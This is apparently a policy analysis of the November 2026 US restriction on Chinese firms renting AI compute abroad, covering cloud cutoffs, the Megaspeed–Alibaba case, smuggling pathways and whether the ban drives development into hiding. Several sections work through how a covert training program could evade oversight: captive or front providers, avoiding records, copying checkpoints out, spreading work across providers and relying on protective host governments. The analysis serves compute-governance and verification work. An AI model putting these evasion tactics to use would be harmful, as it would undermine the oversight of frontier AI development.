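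So far, the largest Chinese customers are shifting their spending rather than their contracts. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and one source put its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips at $4.2 billion or more. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar plans. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, relaying Reuters, reports that none of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Chinese factories are already struggling to make enough chips.

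By early December, reporters had described cancelled plans and a landlord ending an intermediary's lease, but no case of a large Chinese developer losing a cluster during a training run. Rentals such as ByteDance's in Johor now depend on BIS. On 1 December the agency confirmed in guidance that some existing operators need its permission by the February deadline, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A property consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* said investors in Johor have become more selective but have not left.

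### Nayara Energy and the Russian withdrawal

Cutoffs from ordinary cloud services are better documented, because the customers were companies that could complain in public. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. On 22 July Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara said Microsoft had acted abruptly and was keeping it from its own data, despite fully paid licenses. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

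Nayara got its services back quickly because it could contest the cutoff publicly. A covert program could hardly ask a court to restore a cluster without explaining what the cluster was for. Nayara also had a second email provider within days, but replacing tens of thousands of accelerators on one network would be much harder.

Russian companies had more warning. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies, with a transition period until 20 March 2024. In March, the Russian software distributor Softline told customers that Microsoft would suspend their access to more than 50 cloud products on that date, but Microsoft then postponed the suspension until the end of the month. On 12 June 2024 the US Treasury announced a similar ban on IT support and on cloud services for such software, effective 12 September.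 Russian firms that depended on the products had to look for replacements, often domestic ones.

The Russian customers had roughly three months between the announcement of each ban and its start. In November 2026, the United States gave data centers with large Chinese tenants 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Both periods are long enough to finish a training run that has already begun. Governments that change the rules for a whole industry tend to give notice because sudden changes also hurt companies they don't want to hurt. A provider that discovers it is hosting a forbidden project doesn't have that reason to wait. A covert customer should expect something closer to Nayara's experience with Microsoft.

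### What the customer loses and keeps

The largest loss for a customer that is cut off is usually time. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The same person expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would have been due in about January 2027, roughly half a year earlier.

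The rule probably isn't responsible for all of that delay. American developers have become better at stopping distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, and Reuters' sources say this has slowed both Moonshot and its Beijing rival Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. Zhipu's next flagship was behind schedule before the rule, which could now delay it until early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation would hurt intermediate releases sooner, while the loss of overseas computing power would matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models. A covert program at the frontier would need those large runs too.

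A customer that is cut off also has to wait again for capacity. A cluster of 80,000 chips on one network takes months to arrange, and a customer with an urgent need is in a weak position to bargain, as Moonshot's large advance payment suggests. The customer may have to fight for a refund of anything it paid in advance, and it may lose any data stored only with the provider. The Israeli military unit that Microsoft partly cut off in 2025 had weeks to move its recordings elsewhere, but Nayara had no time to prepare.

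For a covert program, the worst consequence of a cutoff could be the loss of secrecy. The provider still has the contract, the payment records and its measurements of the cluster, and it may have a strong incentive to hand them to a government to show that it was deceived. Even a cutoff for an unrelated reason can lead lawyers, lenders and officials to look through old contracts.

A customer keeps whatever it copied out before the cutoff. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 75 minutes. The customer also keeps its code, its experimental results and what its researchers have learned. An unfinished run is less useful, but a checkpoint preserves nearly all the computing done so far. If a full checkpoint is three times the size of the weights, or 16.8 terabytes, the same line can transfer it in under four hours. A customer that copied one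 out each day would lose little more than a day's computing.

### The odds of an uninterrupted run

How much a cutoff matters depends on how long the program needs the chips. Suppose the chance of a cutoff is the same each month, h, and doesn't depend on what happened in earlier months. The chance of getting through one month is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n months is:

(1 − h)ⁿ

The table applies this to a three-month training run and a two-year program, with a monthly chance of 1 percent or 5 percent. These values are only illustrations.

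| Monthly chance of a cutoff | Three months without a cutoff | Two years without a cutoff | Average number of cutoffs in two years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 97 percent | 79 percent | 0.24 |
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 29 percent | 1.2 |

A single three-month run would probably finish without losing its cluster in either case. At 5 percent a month, a two-year program would probably lose its cluster at least once. A frontier program is closer to the two-year case, because it runs experiments before the final run and develops more models afterward.

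Nobody knows which value is more realistic. Reporters described very few cutoffs of Chinese tenants in the four years after October 2022, which suggests a low rate, but most rentals never became public. The rate also changes over time. Oracle's cancellation, the new rule and DayOne's decision all came within a few weeks, after years in which little happened. A customer that judged its risk by those years would have badly underestimated it in November 2026.

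### Several providers and frequent copies

One objection to the formula is that losing a cluster doesn't end a program that has a recent checkpoint and another cluster to move to. The program loses only the time it takes to move. If each cutoff causes a three-month delay, the two-year program in the table would lose about three weeks on average at 1 percent a month, and 3.6 months at 5 percent. A determined program could tolerate either delay.

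The three-month estimate may be reasonable in normal conditions, since Datasection's first chips reached Japan the month after it signed its contract. But Moonshot's Indonesian cluster wasn't due to start operating until 2027 at the earliest, and replacements have become harder to find since the November 2026 rule. If each move took a year, the average loss at 5 percent a month would exceed 14 months.

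Spreading the work over several providers helps if the program can continue after losing any one of them, but makes things worse if the run needs all of them at once. With ten providers, each with a 1 percent monthly chance of a cutoff, the chance that all ten last three months is 74 percent, compared with 97 percent for a single provider. If the monthly chance is 5 percent, the chance that all ten last three months falls to 21 percent. A developer would probably design the run to drop a lost provider and continue more slowly on the other nine.

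Backup providers don't protect a customer against an event that makes all of them unavailable at once. Nearly all the providers a Chinese company might use buy chips from Nvidia and fall under the same American rule, and some in Southeast Asia have the same lenders. If such an event had a 2 percent chance of happening each month, the customer would have about a 62 percent chance of getting through two years without one, however many backups it had.

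A cutoff is most likely to be only a delay for a program that has nothing to hide. Moonshot, whose plans were public, lost a contract and started asking about compute in Europe. A covert program could also resume from a checkpoint, but it couldn't regain its secrecy if the cutoff exposed it. If such a program had a 5 percent chance of being cut off each month, and one cutoff in five happened because someone had discovered it, its chance of exposure would be 1 percent a month and about 21 percent over two years.

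### Chips that the program owns

A company that bought H100s before the controls, or smuggled them afterwards, can keep using them whatever BIS decides about rentals, because no provider can switch them off. Export controls can deny the owner new chips, spare parts and support, so its cluster shrinks gradually as hardware fails. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips overseas than other Chinese developers do. Developers that combine Nvidia chips at home with Chinese-made chips are less exposed to a cutoff.

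An owner can still lose the use of all its chips at once. The government of the country where the chips are can search the building, seize the equipment or disconnect the electricity. It is unlikely to do this if it is running the program, but quite likely to if it has agreed to forbid such programs and finds one. A foreign power could also sabotage the site.

The owner also has more money at stake. Datasection agreed to pay roughly $54,400 for each B200. At that price, the 82,000 needed to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days would cost about $4.5 billion, compared with $1.1 billion to rent equivalent computing power for the same period. If the authorities closed the site a week after training began, the owner would lose the hardware, while a renter that had paid half in advance, as Moonshot agreed to do, would lose about $550 million. Over two years of continuous use, however, renting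 would cost more, at nearly $9 billion, and the owner would still have the chips at the end.

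## Providers controlled by or dependent on the customer

A customer that doesn't own chips and doesn't trust ordinary providers can rent from a captive provider, meaning one that it controls or that depends on it for most of its income. A captive provider holds legal title to the chips and bills the customer as any other provider would, but it has little reason to report the customer or turn it away. The argument against renting compute for a covert program relies on the provider having interests of its own, so it applies less to captive providers.

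### Between renting and owning

A provider can become dependent on a customer for financing. Few new data center companies can afford thousands of accelerators, so a customer may pay much of the rent in advance, and the provider uses that money to buy the chips. If the advance covers most of the hardware's price, the customer has in effect bought the cluster, although the provider owns it and could rent the chips to others after the contract ends.

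A provider can also be captive to a tenant that supplies most of its revenue, as ByteDance probably does for DayOne. DayOne's move to drop Speedmatrix as soon as the United States blacklisted it is poor evidence of how it would treat its main tenant. Its lenders had reason to want Speedmatrix gone, but they presumably rely on the main tenant's rent for much of their repayment. Still, DayOne has other customers and wants more chips, so it could refuse an order from its largest customer.

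A front is a company that exists mainly to hold chips or sign contracts for someone else, who supplies the money and makes the decisions. Using one is close to owning the chips under another name. But to outsiders, a front can look much like an independent new company with one big customer, because both have short histories and rely on other people's money.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean cloud company with seven foreign subsidiaries, three of them in Malaysia. It grew out of the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. According to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times, businesswoman Alice Huang helped spin off the unit in early 2023, a few months after the first American chip controls. She briefly owned it through the British Virgin Islands, then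 sold it in November 2023 to Swiftdata, a little-known Singaporean company. Nvidia soon made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. The Information reported that Nvidia had introduced Huang to Alibaba in 2022, before the controls.

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary it set up in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and on 18 June agreed to prepay up to $474 million in fees. Megaspeed pledged shares in Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary, as security. Megaspeed's recorded imports of Nvidia chips began the same month, with 60 H200 servers in Indonesia and 30 servers in Malaysia containing the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China.

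Estimates of what Megaspeed bought vary widely. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* cites the New York Times' 2025 figure of about $2 billion. Bloomberg later counted about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in Malaysian and Indonesian trade records, more than a thousand times the cash Megaspeed had in its founding year. Reuters reviewed internal documents covering 110 contract approvals worth $13.3 billion. Approved contracts can include orders that never arrived, so the trade records are the better guide to what Megaspeed had. At the price Datasection paid, $4.6 billion would buy about 85,000 B200s, roughly enough to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days. But Megaspeed also bought older chips and spread its purchases across at least two countries.

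Reuters' documents also suggest that Apex paid for the machines. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes two entries involving Apex: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, not far above the $3.1 million that Indosat paid for each rack of 72 Blackwells. If these were similar racks, Apex's deposit covered their full price.

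A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the 2024 prepayment was in effect a deposit, and that companies like Megaspeed usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. This is a reasonable defense against the suspicion that the payments were improper, since Moonshot also agreed to a large advance payment. But Megaspeed may still have depended too heavily on Alibaba to refuse it anything.

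US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would have broken the export controls. Bloomberg has reported that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba, but BIS did not treat such rentals of chips in Southeast Asia as illegal at the time. Reuters could not tell from the internal documents who used the chips, whether Chinese companies accessed them remotely, or whether any had gone to China.

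### Investigation and blacklisting

According to a government statement summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list a month later. The request was part of the investigation that the United States opened in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. In October 2025, Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed under Singaporean law.

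The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and resigned on 12 November. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Hindustan Times reported that Reuters could not verify this, and China calls the accusation "groundless." On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed.

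On 23 November (24 November in Asia), the department blacklisted Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, four of its subsidiaries, and Apex. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS did not say which chips it meant or where they might have gone. It can blacklist a company on the basis of risk, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed or Apex smuggled anything.

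Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips. A credible census could largely settle the smuggling accusation by confirming that the chips are where they should be, but it would not establish how far Megaspeed depended on Alibaba.

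### What the three premises are worth

A captive provider can see as much of its customer's work as any other provider with the same equipment, but outsiders learn nothing from this unless the provider tells them what it sees. It could also avoid keeping records that would interest an investigator. Reuters had Megaspeed's contract approvals but could not identify the users.

Customer identification has a similar weakness. A captive provider knows who its customer is, and the November 2026 rule relies on the provider to tell the company selling it chips. The seller would also have to investigate the provider. Bessent accused Nvidia of selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", which is a criticism of those checks that Megaspeed implicitly rejected in its denial. Checking shareholders might not have been enough, because Megaspeed's parent was Singaporean and Alibaba's subsidiary was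 its customer and creditor, not its owner. Under BIS's claim that the 2023 control covered any site with one main restricted user, the control would catch many captive providers, but only if someone identified that user.

The provider is also unlikely to cut off its customer voluntarily, and it may face contractual penalties if it does. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security for certain obligations. If ending Apex's access breached those obligations, Speedmatrix would have risked losing its equipment. Apex would probably have needed an American license to take the restricted chips itself, but it might have been able to force a sale.

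Other companies can still interrupt a captive provider's work. Speedmatrix rented space from DayOne, which could end the leases without Speedmatrix's consent. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before any government blacklisted it. A captive provider can reduce its dependence on some of these companies by taking over their roles. In 2025 another Megaspeed subsidiary, MSFusion, agreed to pay 263 million ringgit (about $64 million) for a data center site in Johor, where it would have had no landlord. Each step costs more money and exposes the program to more of the risks of ownership, and the chips still have to come from Nvidia or one of its few competitors.

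### The traces that remain outside

Journalists pieced together much of the Megaspeed story from other people's records. Large chip purchases are the hardest to hide, because the manufacturer, the server vendor and two countries' customs services may each have a record. Purchases many times larger than a company's cash also raise the question of who is paying. But a purchase record doesn't prove that the chips stayed at their destination. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. No court has convicted them.

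BIS must now license most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia. This creates a record that did not exist when Megaspeed started buying, and it lets BIS ask about a buyer before the chips leave. Sellers to many other countries still decide for themselves whether they need a license because of who a customer's tenants are.

Corporate filings were the clearest evidence of Alibaba's connection. A creditor generally registers its claim on a borrower's assets so that it can enforce the claim if the borrower fails, and Apex's claim was still on the Malaysian register on 11 November 2026. A customer that wanted to hide its link to a provider would have to give up that protection. The Straits Times also found that Apex's registered address was in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada, and that one of Apex's directors had been a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company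 since 2016. At Swiftdata's address, a reporter found an interior design firm whose co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. That proves little, since small holding companies often have no office.

Payments are better evidence than addresses, but fewer people can see them. A source told Reuters that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The prepayment reported from Singapore's company records was at most $474 million. The banks and auditors involved presumably know much more than the public, but they owe their clients confidentiality. Apex's auditor declined to comment.

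Power company records can lead officials to a large site, and the site's staff can reveal who uses it. A captive site needs technicians, managers and accountants, some of whom will know who the customer is. Reuters and Bloomberg both relied on people close to the companies, and Reuters also saw internal documents that someone must have shared. A program that relied on a few trusted employees at the provider and based its researchers abroad would reduce this risk but not remove it.

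These traces were slow to lead to action. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed 29 months after its imports began in June 2024, long enough for about nine 90-day training runs. Chips that Speedmatrix already had could keep running for 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to its parent, and DayOne then allowed up to 90 more days. Megaspeed is an imperfect guide to a covert program because its customers were not evading an enforced ban on renting. Customers evading such a ban would hide more carefully, but investigators would also have a clearer violation to pursue.

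### Host governments that protect the arrangement

Most of this evidence is easier to collect with the host government's help. Singapore and Malaysia have company registers that journalists can consult, Singapore took part in the 2025 inspection, and Malaysia advised its data centers to drop the blacklisted companies. Singapore complained that the United States had given it only "limited" help with its own investigation into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests. After the blacklisting, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the Megaspeed investigation would continue.

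A government that wanted to protect the provider could refuse inspections, close the company records, supply electricity from a state utility and stop a landlord from evicting the provider. Such a country would be a particular problem for an international agreement on AI that it had not joined. The government still couldn't make advanced chips, so its protection would help the provider most after the chips had arrived.

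Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could punish countries for this by restricting imports from them, lowering their export control status, or imposing new license requirements for advanced chips. New license requirements would change little for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where sellers already need licenses, though BIS could review applications more strictly. Import restrictions would hurt more, but they would fall largely on manufacturers with no connection to data centers and on their American customers. A host country might therefore doubt that Washington would use them over one hidden cluster.

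Recent enforcement gives a host some reason for doubt. CNA reports that before the Megaspeed listing, the Commerce Department had not blacklisted anyone since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the department was holding back on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies while the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with China. Public pressure changed this quickly, at least for Megaspeed. It may also be hard to tell whether a government is being protective or just slow. Singapore's police confirmed their investigation more than a year ago and have not announced a result.

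The penalties matter most to a country that wants more American chips and access to American customers, and less to one that already has enough chips for a single training run or values the program more than trade with the United States. A customer training a model in the second kind of country would have little to fear from a provider it controls, but the host government could seize the cluster or demand the finished model in exchange for its protection.

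## Whether closing the rental route pushes development into hiding

A cluster rented in Johor involves a provider, a landlord, lenders and a chip supplier, and the US government has some leverage over most of them. Smuggled chips in a data center in China involve fewer companies, most of them out of American reach. If developers who can no longer rent turn to smuggled chips, the United States could know less about their work than it did while it tolerated rentals.

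### The case against closing the route

The argument has four premises:

1. Authorities can watch and stop rented computing more easily than computing on chips the developer owns.
2. Developers who lose their rentals will still want the computing power.
3. They can get a useful amount of it in other ways.
4. Those other ways are harder to see.

If all four premises hold, closing the rental route hides some work that authorities could have watched. Heim and Egan relied on the first premise in 2023 when they advised BIS to monitor rentals instead of banning them. That premise is most convincing for an ordinary provider with many customers and weakest for a captive one.

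Developers will almost certainly still want the chips. Moonshot stepped up its search in Europe after dropping its Indonesian contract. A Tencent cloud executive called limited chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI, according to a letter to the Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and three co-signatories (2026).

Banning large rentals could increase chip smuggling by removing an easier alternative. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review ask why anyone would have diverted chips into China while renting computing power from a neighboring country appeared to be legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, which implies that they have other paths that are harder or riskier.

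How much they can get by those paths is much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, or about 17,000 a month from October 2022. At that rate, replacing the 1.2 million that Chinese firms are thought to rent would take nearly six years. Smugglers now deal in Blackwells, each equivalent to several H100s, so the current rate is probably higher, but they would still have to multiply it several times to replace the rented compute within a year.

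The other ways of getting compute vary in how visible they are. Chinese companies buy domestic chips openly. Smuggling has left traces in customs data, court filings and even Chinese government procurement records, though these often appeared only long after the chips arrived. A developer could also keep renting through an intermediary that hides the developer's identity. The provider would still have the bills and measurements, but the contract would name the wrong customer.

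### The case for closing it

Supporters of closing the route mostly start from its size. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the rentals journalists have reported could raise China's access to advanced AI computing by at least 60 percent in 2026. The calculation uses King's lower bound of about 670,000 H100-equivalents. With a 60 percent increase, rented chips would be about 38 percent of the new total, which is close to ChinaTalk's April estimate of the rented share but nearly twice its November estimate.

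If developers can replace only a small part of the compute they rent, closing the route slows them down whether or not anyone can see what they do next. Visibility would be worth keeping only if someone used it to prevent harm, and supporters of closing the route can point to several years in which governments used it little. BIS's enforcement arm did not begin listing the countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely until August 2026, nearly four years after the first controls. The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department had earlier drafted and then shelved rules, including one limiting sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers in late November.

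Governments that investigated were slow to share what they knew. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said her government began investigating Megaspeed on its own in February 2025. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore realized only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. Singapore was investigating suspected false declarations about servers, a more conventional matter than rentals and one where both governments already had clear powers.

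The visibility of rentals was of some use. American intelligence agencies may have followed rentals without saying so, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies avoid data centers in the United States for this reason. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House knew or believed that Moonshot had used particular Nvidia systems in Thailand. Journalists also found out about many deals because the companies involved had no strong reason to hide them. Their reports allowed estimates of how much China was renting and helped build the political case for stopping it.

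The four signatories of the February letter to the Senate also doubt that knowing the customer is enough. They cite research by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found nearly three-quarters of suppliers in the Chinese military's AI contracts were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A provider could identify such a company, see that it was training a language model, and still not know whether the military would use the model.

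### Positions in Washington and the industry

The signatories urged the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act, writing that "physical possession of advanced chips is no longer required to leverage their capabilities." They did not discuss where Chinese developers might go if they could no longer rent. They said the bill would extend BIS's authority without itself imposing new restrictions, so a senator could support it and still want BIS to license rentals generously.

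FDD Action, an advocacy organization that favors a more assertive American foreign policy, wants a stricter outcome. Its *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls for prohibiting access by foreign adversaries, requiring customer checks and giving BIS clear power to enforce both. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in similar terms. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

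IAPS supports the bill but worries that it could push developers from one kind of cloud service to another. The Senate's text covers infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents servers, but not platform services, in which the customer trains a model using software that the provider manages. A barred developer could therefore switch to a platform service, so IAPS wants the Senate to cover both. The switch would probably make the developer easier to watch, because the provider of a managed platform runs much of the software that a bare-metal customer would control. But leaving platform services open for this reason would still give the developer the same computing power.

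The House version also appears to cover software services. IAPS points out that this could give BIS authority over foreigners' access to American AI models as well as chips, and advises Congress to limit that authority carefully if it wants to grant it.

Companies that sell or rent out chips have mostly objected on commercial grounds. In August, Nvidia blamed export controls for having "forfeited the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors" and warned that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next." Nvidia is also predicting that restrictions will displace developers, but toward Chinese chip makers rather than smugglers. If that happened, the American government could no longer influence those developers by restricting their supply of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has a financial interest in the argument, though the Chinese companies' plans to buy more domestic chips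 give it some support.

Nvidia also warned its customers that the Act could expose cloud providers and their clients to legal action, according to sources cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Udinmwen quoted one reaction to Nvidia's own limit on partners' Chinese revenue: "It will definitely hurt business." The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favors free markets, concedes in *AI Export Controls* that legislation on remote access would probably hold back adversaries, but argues that it would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

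### China, Malaysia and Singapore

Beijing objects to the rule as interference in lawful trade. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," and experts who predicted that it would not stop China's AI development. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In their published statements, neither ministry addressed whether Chinese developers would turn to less visible sources of chips.

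Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbors. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the country's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower if data center operations were disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction were postponed. Even so, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV, "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

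On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but would not accept restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest and make chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) connects these remarks to the remote access rule, but Anwar was talking about chip manufacturing rather than chip rental, so they are weak evidence of how Malaysia would treat a Chinese tenant whose provider failed to get a license.

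Singapore's ministries said they do not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. In the same statement, reported in The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, they said they were working with American officials on "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Both governments thus care more about keeping their data centers supplied than about keeping any particular Chinese customer, so a developer barred from renting openly can't count on their help to rent secretly.

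### Stockpiling and resale in November 2026

Reuters reported on 12 November, several days before BIS announced its rule, that traders and intermediaries were stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips in China because demand had risen. It cited two people familiar with the matter. According to the Hindustan Times, which carried the story, buyers feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would lead to a wider crackdown on smuggling.

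That fear would make buyers hurry even if nobody had restricted renting. The same story described companies trying to reserve rental capacity overseas, so Chinese firms seem to have been trying every available route to chips at once. The reporting shows that grey-market demand was rising, but it gives no quantities or prices. It also can't be evidence of a response to a rule that did not yet exist.

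More direct evidence of the rule's effect came afterward, when CNBC reported that sellers were offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia chips and that brokers had discussed deals for thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had explicitly blamed the new restrictions. Two other people said the chips appeared to have been meant for data centers that would rent to Chinese companies.

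These chips could reduce displacement if they are sold to an American cloud company, which would put them out of Chinese developers' reach, or add to it if they are sold to a smuggler, who would take them into China. Morrison Foerster notes that the new license requirement also covers transfers within the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries, with an exemption for American companies. A seller in Malaysia can therefore sell most easily to an American buyer, but one who can neither find one nor get a license might be tempted by the grey market. Five thousand B300s would be equivalent to about 17,000 H100s by total processing performance, roughly what smugglers have brought into China in an average month. No published report identifies the buyers.

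*US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) also reports a Shenzhen vendor's claim that he sells to Russians and Iranians as well. If the claim is true, the Chinese grey market supplies other embargoed countries, but it does not show whether his sales have grown since the rule took effect.

Rental prices point weakly in the same direction as the resales. The hourly price of a B300 fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19 in late November, according to a Liquid Compute index cited in Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said operators that had served Chinese customers had surplus capacity and wanted American customers. A 7 percent fall is consistent with Chinese tenants leaving the open market, but prices can move that much in a month for other reasons. The price of smuggled B300s inside China would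 be more informative, because it should rise if former tenants are competing to buy them.

### The pathways that C4ADS traced

A September analysis by C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It identified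 opaque corporate ownership as a third pathway, using Megaspeed as its example. C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China but does not establish that they do.

At $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips. Adding the universities' 56 makes about 500, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and expects the true volume to be much larger. Its evidence can establish that the pathways exist but can't be used to estimate their capacity.

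All of this happened while Chinese companies could still rent. The universities presumably had reasons to want their own chips, such as keeping sensitive work away from a foreign provider. Other buyers also obtained restricted chips before the ban. Reuters found that a university with close links to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions the recent discovery of B300s in a data center used by China Telecom. Smuggling and renting coexisted and to some extent served different customers. Some of the work most worth watching was probably never done on rented chips.

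The Megaspeed case also suggests that closing the rental route could reduce smuggling. While renting to Chinese companies was tolerated, a little-known company in Singapore or Malaysia could explain an order for thousands of Blackwells by saying it had customers to rent them. Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China instead. Now that large rentals to Chinese companies require a license, a seller has more reason to question such an order. The new license requirement for the region, Megaspeed's blacklisting and Nvidia's halt on server shipments came within days of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate from that of the rental restriction.

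### Chinese-made chips

The best-documented response among large companies is that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move some of their Nvidia spending to Chinese chips. So far these are only intentions, reported by unnamed sources, and some of the orders may have to wait because Chinese chip makers can't meet existing demand.

A shift to Huawei's chips would protect the work from an American cutoff, but it wouldn't necessarily hide it. Tencent has no evident reason to conceal that it runs a data center full of Chinese chips. Outsiders would have fewer records to consult, though, because no foreign provider, lender or customs service would be involved. If China joined an international agreement, inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory. Without an agreement, foreign governments would have to rely on satellite images, public statements and intelligence.

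### What partial replacement would mean

Suppose Chinese companies lost all 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents and replaced part of them with smuggled chips. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and ignores Chinese-made chips.

| Share of lost rentals replaced | Smuggled chips added | Total smuggled chips | Net loss of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
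| 10 percent | 120,000 | 780,000 | 1.08 million |
| 25 percent | 300,000 | 960,000 | 900,000 |
| 50 percent | 600,000 | 1.26 million | 600,000 |

In every row, Chinese developers have less computing power in total and more of it on smuggled chips. Someone who mainly wants to slow China's AI industry would favor closing the route in all three cases. Someone who mainly fears a hidden frontier program would care more about the third column and about who owns the chips. A quarter of the lost rentals would be enough to match Grok 4's training run in under two months, but only if one program collected all 300,000 chips on one network. Smuggled chips spread among dozens of universities and companies add much less to the risk of a hidden frontier program.

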